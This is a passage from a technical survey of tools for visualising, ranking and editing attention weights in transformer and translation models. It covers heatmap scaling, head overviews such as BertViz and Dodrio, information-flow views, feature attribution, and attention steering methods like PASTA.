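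A single very high weight causes the opposite problem. If one word has a weight of 0.70 and the lowest weight is 0.001, a word with a weight of 0.05 falls at 0.07 on the colour scale and looks almost blank, even though it has six times the weight it would have if all words were weighted equally.

Rescaling also makes two runs hard to compare. Changing the question usually changes the lowest and highest weights, so the same shade of blue stands for a different weight in each run. Printing the two end values beside the colour scale would reveal all of these problems, and keeping the scale fixed between runs would make them comparable.

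### Trimming the sentence

Leaving out words also saves space. In both the 2018 library and NLIZE, Liu and colleagues draw a dependency tree beside the sentence. This tree links each word to the word it grammatically depends on, usually with the main verb at the top. They use it to trim the "decorative structure", their term for the descriptive words and phrases lower in the tree.

One 22-word premise in their examples describes a very young child in a plaid coat and a winter hat making a snowball "in a large pile of snow". The hypothesis is the same sentence without "very young". The pair requires a matrix of 22 by 20, or 440 cells. Shortening both sentences to "A child makes a snowball" would reduce the matrix to 25 cells.

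But the trimmed words may be the ones that matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced "pile" with "heap" in the hypothesis, the model's prediction changed from entailment to neutral, and the attention map showed that it had not aligned the two words well. Trimming the sentences to their main clauses would remove both words, which are in the phrase "in a large pile of snow" and its counterpart. The tree ranks words by grammatical role, and a model can easily make a mistake on a low-ranked word.

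If an interface trims a sentence that the model still reads in full, the hidden words keep their share of the attention, and the visible cells in a row no longer sum to 1. For example, if "child" gives 0.7 of its attention to hidden words and 0.2 to "snowball", the "snowball" cell may be the darkest one visible in the row even though most of the attention goes to hidden words. An extra column for the total hidden weight would make this clear.

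Trimming works best for long single sentences. Liu and colleagues found that a whole paragraph, even when simplified, was too long for a graph or matrix, so they added the sentence bars.

### Colouring the text itself

A tool can also colour the words in the text itself instead of making a separate drawing. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats the text as a one-row heatmap that wraps like an ordinary paragraph. Clicking a token selects its row of the attention map and colours every other token by how much the selected token attends to it. The medical interface in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) also marks words by their attention weights.

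In a model with separate input and output texts, such as a translator, clicking an input token shows its attention to the rest of the input. Clicking an output token colours both texts, because the token attends to the input and to the output so far. Li and colleagues used the display to examine an English-to-Chinese translation model. In some heads, an output token attended to source tokens with the same meaning, while in others it attended to the whole corresponding sentence. Readers can recognise the second pattern immediately in coloured text, because one whole sentence is coloured. In a matrix, they would first have to find the sentence boundaries.

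This display needs hardly any extra room because the text has to be on the screen anyway. Like a graph view, it grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Readers also see the words in context and have no labels to trace. *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008) describes scrollbars that mark where a search term occurs. For texts that run over many screens, similar marks could show where the heavily attended words are.

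Its main limitation is that it shows only one row at a time. To see which question words attend to a particular sentence, a user has to click each question word in turn and remember the colours. BiDAF would need a further adjustment because only its paragraph words have rows in the matrix. Clicking a question word would have to select a column, and the weights in a column don't sum to 1.

### What zooming costs

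Cockburn and colleagues distinguish overview-and-detail interfaces, which show the overview and the detail side by side, from zooming interfaces, which replace one with the other. Despite its name, the zoomable view is mostly an overview-and-detail interface, because the bars stay on the screen while a matrix is open. But it shows only one sentence's matrix at a time, so a user comparing candidate answers in two different sentences has to click back and forth between their matrices.

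Yang, Nobre and colleagues (2022), in *The Pattern is in the Details*, measured some of the drawbacks with 45 people recruited online. Each cell of a large matrix contained a line chart too small to read until enlarged. In the overview-and-detail version, people dragged a box over the matrix, and the nine charts inside it appeared in a second panel. In the zooming version, they turned the mouse wheel until the charts appeared in the matrix itself.

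| Task | Overview and detail | Zooming |
|---|---|---|
| Find a marked cell and read its chart | 17.4 s | 12.1 s |
| Search a region for matching charts | 26.3 s | 14.5 s |
| Inspect a cell, then find the largest cluster | 15.8 s | 16.5 s |

Accuracy was about the same, and the small difference on the last task was not statistically reliable. Twelve people complained about having to remember a position in the matrix and find it again in the detail panel. On the last task, 11 said having both views at once helped. For attention, the searching task probably overstates the difficulty within a sentence, because one click opens the whole sentence, not just nine cells. The task is closer to the case where a developer doesn't know which sentence contains the fault and has to open them one after another.

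An earlier experiment, *Pointing and beyond*, found almost the reverse. People had to find which of nine rectangles had rounded corners, and they could see the corners only when zoomed in. They were fastest when they could zoom and also had an overview, and slowest with zooming alone. Cockburn and colleagues describe similar disagreements throughout this research and attribute many to differences between tasks. In one map-navigation study they review, adding an overview slowed people down if the map's labels already adapted to the zoom level, although people still preferred having the overview.

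Memory seems to explain part of the pattern. Cockburn and colleagues report an experiment by Plumlee and Ware in which zooming worked better than multiple views when people had little to remember, but worse when the task relied heavily on visual memory. Checking one suspicious sentence requires little memory, but comparing how "many" matches numbers in four different sentences requires much more, so a tool that could keep several matrices open would suit that task better.

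Developers can find the right bar to open more easily when the bars' colours predict what is inside. The review also covers studies of a browser for large tree diagrams, which worked well when the visible labels gave strong clues to what lay further down and poorly when the clues were weak. In an attention display, the clue is the summary statistic shown by each bar's colour. A developer looking for the strong weight in sentence C would find it quickly if the bars showed the maximum, but would open C last if they showed the mean.

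The text should also stay readable. Cockburn and colleagues summarise a study in which Hornbæk and Frøkjær gave people scientific articles in three formats. Readers were fastest but understood least when the screen shrank most paragraphs until they clicked them. They took longest and understood most with ordinary text and an overview at the side. None of these experiments used attention weights, but a developer judging whether a model picked the right sentence also has to understand the paragraph. This favours Liu and colleagues' layout, which shows the full paragraph along with the bars.

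### Inputs of 100,000 tokens

BiDAF's paragraphs are much shorter than the inputs current models process. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes experiments on inputs of around 100,000 tokens. In a text generator, one attention map of that size contains about 5 billion weights, excluding the half that is always zero. At 20 tokens per sentence, the overview alone would need 5,000 bars, one per sentence, which is more than the number of pixels across most screens.

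More levels would solve the problem of space. The text could be split into 20 sections of 25 paragraphs, each with ten sentences of 20 tokens. A user could then get from the whole text to a single token's weight in three clicks, seeing only 75 marks. But the top-level summaries cover so much text that they can obscure a token with a high weight. If attention were spread evenly, each section would have a total of 0.05. A token with a weight of 0.01, a thousand times the even share, would raise its section's total only to about 0.06. Under min-max rescaling, whether that total looked important would depend on the other sections.

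*VADIS* (2025), a tool for searching document collections, summarises attention across a whole collection so that users don't have to examine each document separately. It also draws a circular map with the most relevant documents near the centre and similar documents close together. It is designed for finding information, and a developer tracing an error would still need a way to inspect individual words.

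*Thought Anchors* (2025) keeps the sentence as its unit and applies it to reasoning traces, the long workings that some models write before answering. Each sentence gets a score for the attention it receives from later ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which reuses the method, counts only attention from sentences several places further on, and only in heads that consistently focus on a few sentences. One plot in *Thought Anchors* has a line for each of the 40 heads in a layer, with the sentences in order along the horizontal axis. A sentence that receives attention from many later ones appears as a peak. The plot takes up far less room than a matrix but doesn't show which later sentences the attention came from. Disabling the focused heads reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones, so the heads appear to matter, although this doesn't prove that each high-scoring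 sentence does.

A tool could also skip the overview and list only the tokens with the highest weights, each with a little of the surrounding text. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* counts how many tokens it takes to cover 75% of the attention from the last token in the input, and finds that a very small number account for most of it. A list with the same cutoff would get longer when the attention is spread out, as with the pruning rule that drops the weakest links up to a quarter of the weight. The first token would often be on the list, for the reason given earlier.

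This works for one row but not for a whole map. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes a model use far fewer attention links. In a small Llama model that can read 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of the links stayed active, and the model predicted text about as well as a version without the restriction. If that proportion held for one full-length map, about 134,000 links would remain, still far too many to draw. According to the paper, most interpretability research uses fairly short inputs, and working with 64,000 to 128,000 tokens "remains an open challenge for the field".

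## Finding the relevant head among many layers

GPT-2 small and the base version of BERT each have 12 layers of 12 heads, so each computes 144 attention maps per sentence. For a 20-token sentence, BERT's maps contain 57,600 weights. The views described so far show one map or a summary of one, so the developer has to work out which map to open.

The relevant head is harder to find in larger models. *Attention of a Kiss* (Cole and Grierson, 2025) gives the number of attention maps for Wan 2.1, an open-weight model that generates videos from written prompts. Its 1.3-billion-parameter version has 30 layers, each with 12 heads that link the prompt to the video, which gives each prompt token 360 maps. The model recomputes these maps each time it refines the video, so the 15 refinement steps Cole and Grierson used produce 5,400 maps per token, not counting those from the separate heads that relate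 parts of the video to each other. Large language models have "potentially thousands of attention heads", according to *LM Transparency Tool* (2024).

### A thumbnail for every head

BertViz, Vig's 2019 extension of Jones's multi-head display, has a model view that shows all the heads at once in a table with one row per layer and one column per head. Each cell contains a tiny graph view without the tokens. Clicking a cell enlarges the graph and adds the tokens.

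The shapes of the attention patterns are enough for a first sort of the heads. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, describe three shapes in GPT-2 small. Horizontal stripes mean that each token attends to itself, and a triangle means that every token attends to the first one. Some heads in the deeper layers have only a few sharp lines, which suggests that they link particular pairs of words. A developer looking for one wrong link can reasonably start with those heads.

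Thumbnails take up a lot of room. If each is 80 pixels wide, 144 of them fill a square 960 pixels wide, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need a square 2,560 pixels wide. Vig and Belinkov's illustration shows only 36 heads.

The first token also dominates many of the drawings. Across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, it received 57% of GPT-2's attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. Those heads all appear as plain triangles, regardless of where the rest of their attention goes.

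Once a developer has picked a head, BertViz's neuron view shows how that head computes a weight. It displays the query and key vectors and multiplies them entry by entry. In the earlier example, "barked" and "dog" had a dot product of 4, which might come from four entries contributing 1 each or from a single entry contributing all 4. Vig and Belinkov used this view on a head that links the items in a list and identified a handful of entries that contributed most to the pattern.

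### Scoring heads over many sentences

A single sentence often can't show what a head does. In "the dog barked", a head that links "barked" to "dog" might be matching verbs with their subjects or attending to the previous word, and the attention map would be the same in both cases.

Vig and Belinkov separated these cases by measuring how much a head's weights vary from one sentence to another:

$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}(x) - \bar{w}_{ij}|}{2 \sum_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x)}$$

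Here x is a sentence, and the barred w is the average weight between positions i and j over all the sentences. A head that always attends to the previous word has the same map for every sentence and scores 0, while a head whose attention depends on the words scores higher, up to 1. Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token from the calculation.

They also measured how much of each head's attention connects words that depend on each other grammatically, and their results show that ranking heads by this measure can mislead a developer. The top head, head 11 in layer 4, scored 42%, but it attends to the previous word regardless of grammar, with a variability of just 0.004. It scored well because neighbouring words in the corpus had a 42% chance of being grammatically linked.

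Wang, Turko and Chau (2021), in *DODRIO*, turned scores of this kind into an overview. Dodrio draws each of BERT's 144 heads as a circle, whose colour and size come from three numbers:

| Score | How Dodrio computes it | Effect on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Similarity between the total attention each word receives and how strongly that word expresses sentiment or affects the prediction | Redder |
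| Syntactic | How often each word's most-attended word is its true grammatical partner, for the type of relation the head predicts best | Bluer |
| Importance | The head's largest attention weight, averaged over the dataset | Larger |

The importance score measures how concentrated a head's attention is, which can differ from how useful the head is. Suppose one head always puts 0.97 of its attention on an uninformative first token, while another divides its attention equally between the two nouns a pronoun could refer to. Unless the calculation leaves out the first token, the useless head scores 0.97 and the useful one scores 0.5.

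The measure can also stop distinguishing between heads. When Wang and colleagues loaded DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with half as many layers, every head scored close to 1 and all the circles were the same size. They concluded that all of its heads are important. It seems at least as likely that all of its heads concentrate their attention, which is weak evidence of how much each one affects the answer. Dodrio can instead size the circles by gradients, which are closer to what someone debugging a model needs because they estimate how much the output would change if the weights changed slightly.

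Scores averaged over a dataset describe a head's usual behaviour, but an error may come from a head that behaved unusually on a single input. In one example, a film review, Wang and colleagues picked a head with a high semantic score and found that "it" attended strongly to "film", the correct referent. Someone debugging a model would instead look for a head that normally links pronouns to the right nouns, then check whether it did so in the sentence the model got wrong.

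### Many sentences in one plot

*AttentionViz* shows individual tokens instead of averaging over them. For each head, it plots the query and key vectors from about 200 sentences as some 10,000 points in one scatterplot. A grid shows the plots for all 144 heads, and clicking one enlarges it. The aim is to place each query close to the keys it attends to, so that the pattern of points shows what the head does.

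Raw query and key vectors often lie in separate clouds, so the tool adjusts them in two ways that leave every attention weight unchanged. First, it adds the same vector to all the keys. This raises all the scores in a query's row by the same amount, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Second, it multiplies every query by a constant c and divides every key by c, so their dot products stay the same. It sets c so that distance matches the dot product as closely as possible. With one set of Wikipedia sentences, the correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.94 across BERT's heads and −0.79 across GPT-2's, where −1 would be a perfect match.

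The shapes are easy to recognise after some practice. A spiral or a scatter of small clumps usually means that a head attends by position, for example to the next word. Searching for a word across the whole grid also helps. If the word's points gather in one cluster in a head's plot, that head probably responds to meaning, and if they are spread out, it probably responds to position.

The plots also showed that GPT-2's query vectors were on average 4.59 units shorter than its key vectors, while in BERT the average difference was only 0.41. Attention maps can't show this imbalance, because scaling queries down and keys up by the same factor leaves the attention weights unchanged. The experts who saw the imbalance couldn't explain it, although a paper published soon afterwards linked uncontrolled growth in query and key lengths to unstable training.

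However, two neighbouring points don't necessarily attend to each other. They may come from different sentences, or in GPT-2 the key may belong to a later word that the query cannot use. Even within one sentence, a nearby key gets a small weight if ten others are just as near. Reducing 64 dimensions to two or three also distorts the distances. One expert asked how to know whether to trust the picture, and another worried that seeing so many heads at once might be overwhelming.

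The bigger obstacle to debugging with AttentionViz is speed. Preparing each text dataset took about three hours on a powerful graphics processor, and users couldn't add new inputs on the fly, such as a sentence the model had just gotten wrong. The tool is therefore better for learning what a model's heads normally do than for tracing a particular error.

### Tracing attention back from the prediction

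*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) traces attention backwards from the prediction. BERT classifies a text using the final vector of the CLS token, so any token that matters must influence that vector, directly or through other tokens. The tool finds every token to which CLS gives more than a threshold weight in at least one head of the last layer. It then finds the tokens that those tokens attend to in the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. It displays the layers as rings around CLS, with earlier layers further out.

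In DeRose and colleagues' tool, a developer can select one word in an early layer and another in a later one, and the tool highlights the heads and intermediate words that connect them. For debugging, this is more direct than a ranking of heads. In one example, the input was the question "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?" and a sentence containing the answer, "more than 50%". When the answer was selected, the tool highlighted "what" in the layer just before and the rest of the question in the layer before that.

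The tool also rates each word's influence on the prediction with up to five circles. It counts the heads that connect the word to the CLS token, directly or through other words, and gives them half as much weight for each layer further back. Suppose one head links CLS to "men" in the last layer, and three heads link "men" to the chosen words in the layer before. The rating over these two layers is (1 + 0.5 × 3) / 2, or 1.25, which the tool rounds up to two circles. A head counts the same whether its attention weight is 0.9 or barely over the threshold.

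The tool can also display two versions of BERT together, the original and one that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on a specific task. Heads that pass the threshold only in the original model are turquoise, those that pass only in the fine-tuned model are purple, and those that pass in both are split between the two colours. In pairs of sentences with different meanings, the fine-tuned model attended to the phrases that differed, while the original model often attended to the phrases they shared. This comparison is useful when fine-tuning goes wrong because it shows which links the new training added or removed. It works because fine-tuning modifies existing heads, whereas head 5 in one model has no particular relation to head 5 in another model trained separately from scratch.

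A threshold can exaggerate these differences. With a cutoff of 0.2, a head whose weight rises from 0.19 to 0.21 turns purple, while one whose weight rises from 0.21 to 0.90 looks unchanged. The tool also counts a link through head 3 followed by a link through head 7 as a path, even if head 7 doesn't use the information head 3 supplied. Because the tool builds its graph from attention weights alone, it leaves out the residual connections.

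### What an average hides

The simplest way to reduce 144 maps to one is to average them. Munz, Väth and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation* when they adapted a translation tool to the transformer. They had designed the tool's graph view for an older type of network with a single attention map from the translation to the source sentence. For the transformer, they ignored self-attention and kept only the attention from the decoder to the source, but this still left several heads in every layer.

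Averaging all the layers and heads linked almost every source word to almost every target word. The early layers alone looked much the same. The last layer showed a clearer alignment but gave too much weight to the final source token. The second-last layer, averaged over its heads, was chosen because its attention map resembled the one from the older network.

Averaging can produce this kind of blur even when every head has a sharp pattern. Suppose a model translates the French "chat noir" as "black cat". One head matches words by meaning, and another matches them by position:

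| Attending word | Meaning head: chat, noir | Position head: chat, noir | Average: chat, noir |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| cat | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the average, each English word's attention looks evenly spread, although it is strongly uneven in both heads. Two heads that spread their attention evenly would give the same average. Taking the larger of the two weights in each cell doesn't help much, because all four cells become 0.9.

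The average also doesn't correspond to anything the model computes. Each head has its own value vectors, and the transformer concatenates the heads' outputs and combines them with learned weights. If the position head's value vectors were close to zero, it would contribute almost nothing to the translation but still count for half of the average. Averaging over layers is also a problem because, in a deep layer, the vector at the position of "noir" already contains information from other words, so a link to it may have little to do with "noir" itself.

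Munz and colleagues called their choice of layer a compromise. Its main limitation is that they chose the layer for how well it matched the expected alignment, so its map is easy to read but may not be the one that mattered most for a given error. In one sentence, their transformer left out "zweisprachigen" ("bilingual"), and the map showed very little attention on that word. This fits the error, but heads in other layers may have attended to the word. The choice also affects which sentences a user checks, because the tool computes some of its warning scores from the same layer.

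Averages can still work as a starting point. Cole and Grierson's interface opens with a map for each chosen prompt word, averaged over all 360 heads, and lets users go down to single layers and heads. Over the 15 steps, these averaged maps start out diffuse and gradually take on the layout of the finished video. Single heads varied much more, with some focusing on the main object, others following the background, and many staying nearly flat throughout. An average is more informative when many heads highlight the same region, so a tool that shows one should at least make it easy to see how much the heads differ.

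### From attention maps to information flow

Attention maps leave out much of what happens in a transformer, such as the residual connections and the feed-forward networks that process each token's vector separately between attention steps. Two newer tools include these parts.

*LM Transparency Tool* starts from the model's prediction and displays only the parts of the network relevant to it. For any block shown, the user can see how much each attention head or feed-forward neuron contributes to the change that block makes. Developers therefore don't have to scan every head, and can skip heads that are prominent across a dataset but irrelevant to this prediction.

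*InTraVisTo* has two linked displays. One is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, where every cell shows the word closest to the model's internal vector at that point. The other is a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows how much information passes between components. To calculate the widths, the tool starts with the final vector and works down, dividing the flow at each step according to the lengths of the vectors that the model adds together:

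$$\text{attention share} = \frac{\lVert \delta_{att} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_{att} \rVert + \lVert x \rVert}$$

Here x is the vector entering the attention step, and δ is what attention adds to it. If x has a length of 8 and δ a length of 2, attention gets 20% of the flow. The tool divides that 20% among the attended tokens in proportion to their weights, averaged over the heads. This averaging would again hide the two opposite heads in the "chat noir" example, because the diagram would show two equal bands of 10%. Lengths also have no sign, so an update that pushes against the final answer gets as wide a band as one of the same length that supports it.

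In one of the paper's examples, Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model with 32 layers, had to reverse the number 13843234. It produced 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. Decoding the vectors added by attention revealed little, but around layer 29 the feed-forward network's output decoded to the correct "8", which never reached the final prediction. Attention maps alone would not have shown this.

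The flow diagram adds less here than the grid does. That feed-forward block had 1.7% of the flow and the other contributions at its layer had at least 1.8%, a gap too small to prove much. Overwriting the internal vector with one for "8" was a stronger test. The model then produced the right eight digits, followed by an extra 3.

When the tool decodes a vector, it always displays the nearest word, even if the vector doesn't correspond to any word. In the digit example, many of the lower cells contain fragments such as "widet" and "ainer". The Sankey diagrams also get crowded. The paper's main illustration covers only the top five layers, and users can reduce the clutter by keeping only the largest attention contributions.

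### Explaining attention through learned features

Several interfaces from 2025 and 2026 show learned features instead of heads and neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that ideally stands for a single concept, such as mathematics or misspelt words. Researchers find features by training an extra network to rebuild the model's vectors, or the output of its feed-forward networks, from a small number of active features for each input. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the answer.

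The interface in *CLT-Forge* (2026) displays such a graph with example texts and an automatically generated description for each feature. Users can group related features into clusters, connect the clusters, and change a whole cluster to see the effect. A readable label gives a developer a much better idea of what to test than a head number does.

Many of these graphs don't explain attention, though. To keep the calculation simple, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fixes the attention weights at their values for the prompt. If a model misreads a chart because one head attended to the wrong bar, the graph could show information from that bar reaching the answer, but not why the head attended to it.

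Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding the result to the graph. The idea follows from the formula for attention scores. If each token's vector is roughly a sum of features, the dot product of a query and a key is roughly a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

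$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_f \sum_g a_{if}\, a_{jg}\, (W_Q f) \cdot (W_K g)$$

Here a is how active a feature is on a token, and the two W matrices turn a token's vector into its query and key. The dot product of 4 between "barked" and "dog" might consist of 3 from a "verb" feature paired with an "animal" feature, 0.5 from other pairs and 0.5 that the features don't capture. The developer would then know why the weight is high, which the earlier views can explain at best in terms of unlabelled vector entries. However, there is far more detail to read, since with 50 active features on each token, a single cell of one attention map has 2,500 pairs.

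Feature graphs also need pruning. The interface in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* keeps the features that together account for 80% of the contribution to the answer and the links that account for 95% of the total effect. It would not show a fault in the features or links it removes.

The labels are another weak point. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that language models usually write the labels and often grade them too. A typical set contains between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and researchers often check only about a hundred by hand. A low grade doesn't show whether the description is poor or the feature mixes unrelated things. Kim and colleagues built an interface to distinguish these two problems. It uses three quality measures to compare descriptions from three language models. An expert also labels a small sample, which a classifier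 uses to label the rest. A developer who starts with 144 unlabelled heads may end up with 16,384 labelled features, and needs to read the example texts behind a label before relying on it to explain an error.

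## Editing an attention weight and rerunning the model

Once a developer has found a suspicious attention weight, the most direct test is to change it and rerun the model. The developer edits the weight in its row of the attention map, which holds the weights for one attending token. The tool rescales the row to sum to 1, replaces the row the model computed, and runs only the stages after the attention step. The developer then compares the new output with the old one.

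### What an edit does to the row

If a token's attention weights over three other tokens are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and a user sets the first to 0, the remaining two sum to 0.30. Dividing all three weights by 0.30 then gives (0, 0.67, 0.33).

The model would have computed exactly this row if it had left the first token out of the softmax. Scores whose exponentials are 7, 2 and 1 produce the original weights, because the exponentials add up to 10. Without the 7 they add up to 3, and the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. In general, if Z is the sum of all the exponentials:

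$$\frac{w_j}{1 - w_1} = \frac{e^{s_j}/Z}{(Z - e^{s_1})/Z} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z - e^{s_1}}$$

Setting a weight to 0 and rescaling the rest of its row has the same effect as setting its score to minus infinity. Text generators use this method to block attention to later tokens. The edit affects only one row, so other tokens can still attend to the first token.

For values other than 0, the result depends on how the tool rescales. It can divide the whole row by its new total, or it can hold the edited weight fixed and rescale only the others:

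| Edit to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | Rescale the whole row | Hold the edited weight |
|---|---|---|
| Set the first weight to 0 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 |
| Set the first weight to 0.35 | 0.54, 0.31, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.22 |
| Set the third weight to 0.90 | 0.39, 0.11, 0.50 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 |

Under the first rule, a developer who sets the third weight to 0.90 gets 0.50, and even moving the slider to 1 would raise it only to 0.53. Liu and colleagues don't say which rule NLIZE uses. A tool should show the rescaled weights, since the model uses those.

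How much an edit changes also depends on the model. The sentence-comparison model of Parikh and colleagues computes two attention maps from the same scores, one from the premise to the hypothesis and one in the opposite direction. Editing a premise word's row in the first map leaves the second unchanged, so to cut the link between two words completely, a developer has to edit both maps or remove the shared score. In a translation model, editing the row for one output word can change that word. The rest of the translation may then change too, because each output word becomes part of the input for the next.

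### Three ways to change a weight

In Lee and colleagues' translation tool, the user changes a source word's weight by dragging a circle along a bar, and the tool recalculates the probabilities of the possible next words. Clicking one of those words continues the translation from there. The method worked on a model built for a real product, the English–Korean model from Papago, a translation service run by the South Korean company Naver.

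In Seq2Seq-Vis, the user selects an output word and clicks on source words to give them more weight. A button applies the new weights, which overwrite the original row. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this on a small model that rewrites dates such as "March 25, 2000" as "2000-03-25". When producing the last digits of a year, the model split its attention between an 8 and a 9 in the input. The user could click on the preferred digit, apply the change and see the effect on the output. Dates are a convenient test because each has only one correct output, so the user knows which digit the model should copy. Clicking is quick but imprecise. It works well for making the model attend much more to one word, but less well for finding the weight at which an output changes.

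NLIZE lets users edit weights in the matrix view, where even a weight near zero has its own cell. Clicking a cell opens a slider. The matrix also makes the side effects of an edit easy to find, because every weight that changes is in the same row. NLIZE can display the current map, the previous one or the difference between them. For the edit from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0, 0.67, 0.33), the difference map would show −0.70, +0.47 and +0.23 in one row and zeros everywhere else. In a graph view, the same changes would be spread over three lines of different thickness, perhaps crossed by other words' lines.

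The tools also differ in how they show the new output. Seq2Seq-Vis draws the edited run in violet over the original in green, and the user can swap the two to make the edited run the starting point for the next experiment. NLIZE shows each prediction as a point in a triangle with one corner for each label. A prediction of 100% entailment lies on the entailment corner, and an even split between entailment and neutral lies halfway between those two corners. The developer can therefore see when an edit shifts the probabilities without changing the label. In one case, an edit moved a prediction from neutral only as far as the boundary with entailment.

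### Letting the tool search for the weights

Lee and colleagues also automated the edit. The user chooses an output word, and the tool searches for the attention weights that make it most probable. For an output word y and a row of weights w, the problem is:

$$\max_w \; \log p(y \mid w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Their software could only run unconstrained gradient descent, which might have produced negative weights or rows that didn't sum to 1. They therefore optimised the pre-softmax scores, which can take any value, and used the softmax to turn them into valid weights. Each score starts at the logarithm of the model's own weight, so the search begins from the model's own attention. For example, the row (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) gives starting scores of about (−0.36, −1.61, −2.30), and applying the softmax to these returns the original row.

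This method has a limitation, which follows from the derivative of the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s_i} = w_i \left( g_i - \sum_k w_k g_k \right)$$

Here g is the rate at which the log probability of the chosen word rises as a source word's weight increases. The bracket compares one source word's g with the weighted average. Because the bracket is multiplied by the current weight, a source word with a weight of 0.001 gets a gradient 700 times smaller than one with a weight of 0.70 and the same bracket value. The search may therefore be slow to find a word that the model gives almost no weight, which is often the word a developer is looking for. A manual edit can raise that weight at once.

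The automatic edit can adjust one row or the rows for a whole sentence. Lee and colleagues found it especially useful for Korean, because the model computes its attention before choosing the next word. A row can therefore mix the alignments of several valid continuations, such as "bass" and "he" in the earlier example. Adjusting the weights to fit the finished translation gave a clearer graph of which source words matched which output words. But this graph shows weights that would favour the translation, not the weights that produced it, so a developer tracing an error also needs to keep the original map.

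Their example of a changed translation uses the same sentence about a bass player. It refers to his "highly distinctive tone and phrasing", and "tone" has two possible Korean translations, one meaning tone of voice and the other timbre. The model strongly favoured tone of voice when "highly" and "tone" had high weights, but it favoured timbre, the right meaning for a musician, when "distinctive" had a high weight.

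A developer looking only at the words would probably have raised the weight of "tone", which would have favoured the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues interpret the shift to timbre as a sign that the model used the musical context. The encoder reads the sentence as a sequence, so its vector for "distinctive" can also contain information about the surrounding words. Raising a word's weight increases the influence of everything in its vector, and editing the weight is one of the few ways to find out what the vector contains.

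### The two greens

The best-known example of a successful edit involves these two sentences:

- Premise: "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea."
- Hypothesis: "A woman is drinking green tea."

The correct label is neutral, because the premise doesn't specify the kind of tea, but Parikh and colleagues' model predicted entailment. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and the model ignores word order, so it had little evidence that anything was missing.

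The attention map showed that the model had aligned the "green" of "green jacket" with the "green" of "green tea". The dependency trees beside the sentences attached the first "green" to "jacket" and the second to "tea". Liu and colleagues noted that the model had no access to this information and suspected that it was treating both words as descriptions of the same thing. To test this, they set the weight between the two words to zero, and the prediction changed from entailment to neutral.

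The debugging loop worked well here. The map suggested a specific fault, and removing the suspect link corrected the answer without changing the words or the model's parameters. The result also fits how the model works. Without the link, "green" has no identical word to be compared with, so the comparison is more like one for a premise that doesn't mention the colour.

Liu and colleagues concluded that grammatical structure might help a model align words. The edit supports this only indirectly, because they read the trees themselves and then chose which link to remove. Removing that link also wouldn't work as a general rule. If the hypothesis were "A woman in a green jacket is drinking", the two uses of "green" should match, and removing the link between them could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

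### What changes in a transformer

A transformer has a row for "green" in every head of every layer, so editing one row in the base version of BERT leaves 143 others that may contain a similar link. A tool could let the user edit the same cell in several heads at once, but the link may serve different purposes in different heads.

Information can also bypass an edit, partly through the residual connections. If a developer removes the link from "barked" to "dog" in layer 6, information from "dog" may already have reached "barked" in an earlier layer. It may also have reached another token, which may pass it on later. Removing the link in every layer blocks only the direct routes. If the output stays the same, the developer has learned only that the model can produce it without that link.

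The size of an attention weight is also a poor guide to how much the output will change when a user edits that weight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that each token's contribution to a language model's output depends on both its attention weight and how its value vector lines up with that output. Doubling the weight of a token whose value vector has little to do with the output will hardly change the output.

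Edits can also create attention patterns that did not occur in training, especially in heads that put most of their attention on the first token. If a row is (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), setting the first weight to 0 and renormalizing the row gives (0, 0.67, 0.33). The last two tokens, which together had 3% of the attention, now have all of it. If the first token's value vector is small, a head that was adding almost nothing starts adding a lot. The output may then change because the pattern is unfamiliar, regardless of what the original link was doing.

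A text generator computes a new row of attention weights in every head for each token it writes. Someone who wants it to rely more on a paragraph throughout a 200-token answer can't edit all those rows by hand, so they need a rule that adjusts the paragraph's columns in each new row.

### Attention steering in language models

Since 2023, researchers have developed such rules, called attention steering. The user marks part of the prompt, and the method raises that part's share of the attention while the model generates text. The marks replace the slider, and the user no longer sees or sets individual weights. Most of this work aims to make models follow instructions or use supplied facts, though a developer could use the same methods to test whether a model had given a passage too little attention.

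*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a method that multiplies the weight of every token the user has not marked by 0.01 in selected heads, then rescales the row. If the third token in (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) is marked, the row becomes about (0.06, 0.02, 0.92). Zhang and colleagues chose multiplication because it preserves the ratios between the marked tokens' weights, whereas adding a large constant to those weights would make them nearly equal. To choose the heads, they applied PASTA to each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that ranked highly on every task.

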